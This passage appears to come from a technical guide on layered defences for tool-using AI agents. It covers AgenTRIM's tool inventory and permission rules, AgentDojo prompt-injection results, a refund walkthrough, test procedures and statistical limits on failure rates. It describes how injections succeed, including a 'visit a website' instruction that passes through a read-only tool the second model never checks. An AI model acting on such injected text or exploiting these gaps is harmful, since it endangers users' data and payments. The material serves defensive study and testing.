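*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks an agent's tool inventory before deployment and restricts its tools at every step. First, software searches the agent's code for tools, writes a prompt for each one, runs the agent, and checks whether the tool ran. A model then writes a new description of the tool from its observed behaviour and labels it high-risk if it makes lasting changes outside the agent, or low-risk if it only reads.

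Across 500 test agents, this process found 99.7% of the tools and invented none. Without the trial runs, the code search reported about 3.5 nonexistent tools for every real one. Tools that don't appear in the code are harder to find. When the researchers hid half of 20 tools from the code search, having a model guess what other tools might exist raised the share found only from 50% to 60%. In a second test, giving the software a list of expected tools raised the share to between 94% and 98%, so an operator should also supply such a list.

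The new descriptions also help a model choose between tools. The researchers put one malicious tool with an advertising-style description among five harmless ones that did the same job. Agents initially favoured the malicious tool, but with the rewritten descriptions they chose it at a rate closer to the one in six expected by chance.

While the agent runs, AgenTRIM decides which tools are permitted from the calls the agent proposes:

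- If all of them are low-risk, the agent may use every low-risk tool.
- If all of them are high-risk, it may use only the tools it proposed.
- If there are both, only the low-risk calls can run, and the agent has to propose the others again at a later step.

A second model then approves or refuses each high-risk call based on a short summary of the task's progress. The dispatcher runs a high-risk call only if the tool is in the permitted set and the second model approves.

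In AgenTRIM, an agent can bring any high-risk tool into the permitted set by proposing it alone, so protection against an injection depends mainly on the second model. That model's summary draws on tool outputs, which may contain the attacker's text. Unlike RACG, AgenTRIM does not require a fact from a trusted source before a high-risk call.

The AgentDojo results were nevertheless good. These figures are for one of the benchmark's standard attacks, called "important instructions":

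| Agent's model | Attack success without AgenTRIM | With it | Ordinary tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 2.3% | 71.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.9% | 2.9% | 67.4% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.2% | 4.3% | 70.1% | 72.2% |

With GPT-4o, AgentDojo's own filter allowed 4.6% of attacks in the same tests, and the agent completed only 62.8% of ordinary tasks. AgenTRIM's improvement over an unrestricted agent probably comes from its progress summary rather than its restrictions. Betser and colleagues saw agents make the same call repeatedly, and the summary includes instructions against this. AgenTRIM took about 1.8 times as long per task and cost about twice as much.

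Most of the attacks that still succeeded came from one injection, an instruction to visit a website. The tool for reading web pages only retrieves content, so it had a low-risk label and the second model never checked it. This injection appeared in 21 Slack tasks and succeeded in about half of them. Labelling every tool high-risk substantially reduced task success. An operator would do better to relabel only the read-only tools that can contact outside addresses or open confidential records.

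### The refund from first message to payment

In this illustrative run, the shop applies all the layers to the request about the broken kettle. Retrieval selects the eight tools from the first section, which already include every prerequisite. The software withholds request_approval while an approval request is open or an approval is in force.

| Time | Event | Visible tools | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
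| 10:00 | The customer reports the broken kettle and gives the order number | find_order, verify_customer, check_refund_policy | The other five tools lack at least one fact |
| 10:01 | find_order returns the order | No change | The other five still lack a fact |
| 10:02 | The shop's identity service confirms the customer's login | The same three and send_message | The customer is verified |
| 10:03 | The carrier's record shows delivery 12 days ago | The same four and request_approval | The refund is within 30 days |
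| 10:04 | The agent requests approval | The four without request_approval | A request is open |
| 10:06 | A manager approves the amount | The same four and issue_refund | All authorization facts are present |
| 10:16 | The dispatcher refuses a call to issue_refund | The four and request_approval | The approval has expired |
| 10:17 | The agent requests approval again | The four without request_approval | A request is open |
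| 10:19 | The manager approves again | The four and issue_refund | The new approval is valid |
| 10:20 | The dispatcher pays the refund | The four without issue_refund | The approval has been used |

The dispatcher refuses the call at 10:16 because the customer takes nine minutes to answer the agent's question. The software builds the tool list at 10:15:55, while the approval is still valid, but the call reaches the dispatcher at 10:16:02, after the approval has expired. Without the second check, the shop would have paid anyway.

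The tools cancel_order and update_address never become visible, although retrieval selected them. The list changes eight times after the first message, and each change can invalidate the prompt cache. The shop could instead leave all eight descriptions in the prompt and use the table to decide which calls the dispatcher accepts.

### A test procedure

An operator should test the combined system on tasks with known correct outcomes, using a simulated payment system. The five groups of tests below use the shop as an example.

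| Group | How to create the tests | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Benign tasks | Take past requests, including rare ones and ones where a needed tool ranks low | The agent completes the task |
| Injected tasks | Put instructions in messages, order notes and web pages, some aimed at tools the task needs | No harmful call runs, and the agent still completes the task |
| Expired approvals | Advance the clock, withdraw the approval or change the order just before the call | The dispatcher refuses, and the agent asks for approval again where that can help |
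| Missing prerequisites | Remove verify_customer from the search index, or make the identity check fail | No payment runs, and the agent reports what is missing |
| Changed tools | Rename a tool, rewrite its description, or add a new tool to a server | The software withholds the tool until the operator has reviewed it |

The two tests for missing prerequisites should end differently. If verify_customer is missing only from the index, the prerequisite step should restore it and the refund should succeed. If the customer fails the identity check, no layer should allow the refund.

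Betser and colleagues ran a related test with 10 ordinary tools and three policies, each requiring a safety tool to run alongside an ordinary one. When the safety tools weren't installed, the unrestricted agent broke the policy every time, while AgenTRIM withheld the ordinary tool and never broke it. When the safety tools were installed, AgenTRIM added the right one every time a call needed it, and rarely added one that wasn't needed. An operator should run both versions, because a system that refuses everything would pass the version without safety tools.

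The log should record which layer withheld each tool at every step. Some tests should send calls directly to the dispatcher, without a model.

The operator then repeats all the tests with one layer switched off at a time. In the shop, each layer should make a visible difference:

- Without fixed removal, injected tasks may reach payroll or database tools.
- Without retrieval, the agent uses more tokens and probably picks the wrong tool more often.
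- Without the state rule, the model sees issue_refund before anyone has verified the customer.
- Without the dispatcher's check, expired approvals lead to payments.

If switching off a layer changes nothing, the layer may be unnecessary, another layer may be stopping the same failures, or the tests may not include a case it is meant to handle. Switching off two layers together can distinguish these explanations. Betser and colleagues tested three reduced versions of AgenTRIM, and attacks succeeded more often in each. Removing the progress summary also caused a significant drop in completed tasks.

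Small samples can hide such differences. If an agent completes 45 of 50 benign tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Using the same tasks for every version makes the comparison more precise.

### What zero failures in 240 trials supports

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

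upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Iyer and Babu observed no successful injections in 240 trials of RACG, so the upper bound on the success rate is about 1.25%. At that rate, if the shop receives 200 hostile messages a month, two or three would succeed. One successful injection in the trials would have raised the bound to about 2%.

The 240 trials consist of 80 tasks, each run with three wordings of the injection. If the wording makes no difference, there are only 80 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 3.75%. The tasks also fall into four families of 20. Under CMTF, the attacks succeeded on every task in one family and on none in the others. If the tasks in a family always succeed or fail together, there are only four independent trials, and the bound rises to about 53%.

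RACG's protection therefore depends more on its rule than on the number of trials. The statistical bound is more useful for parts that can fail unpredictably, such as the models that select tools or judge calls. But it covers only attacks like those in the sample, and an attacker who studies the system may find others.

An operator needs about 300 independent trials without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to support a claim of below 0.1%. Trials that vary the task, the tool or the location of the injection add more information than trials that reword the same attack.

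### Which layers to add first

For a small agent that only reads data, the operator should start with fixed removal and read-only credentials. Retrieval helps little with a dozen tools because the list is already short. The operator should also check whether any tool can send data out, as a tool for reading web pages can. If the agent needs both private data and the web, the first state rule should block outside addresses once the agent has read the private data.

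An agent with hundreds or thousands of tools needs retrieval first, because it can't work well with all their descriptions in its prompt. From the start, the operator should limit the search to tools the user is allowed to use and add the prerequisites of the tools it finds. State rules can follow, beginning with the tools that change something, because writing contracts for the whole catalogue would take a long time. A read-only tool needs a contract mainly when another tool depends on its result.

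For an agent that moves money, the dispatcher's check on payments comes first, even if the agent has only five tools. The check must verify the exact recipient and amount, require a current approval from a trusted source, and allow only one payment per approval. A payment credential that can only refund the original card comes next, because it limits the damage if the check has a bug. Retrieval can wait until there are so many tools that the model starts choosing the wrong ones.
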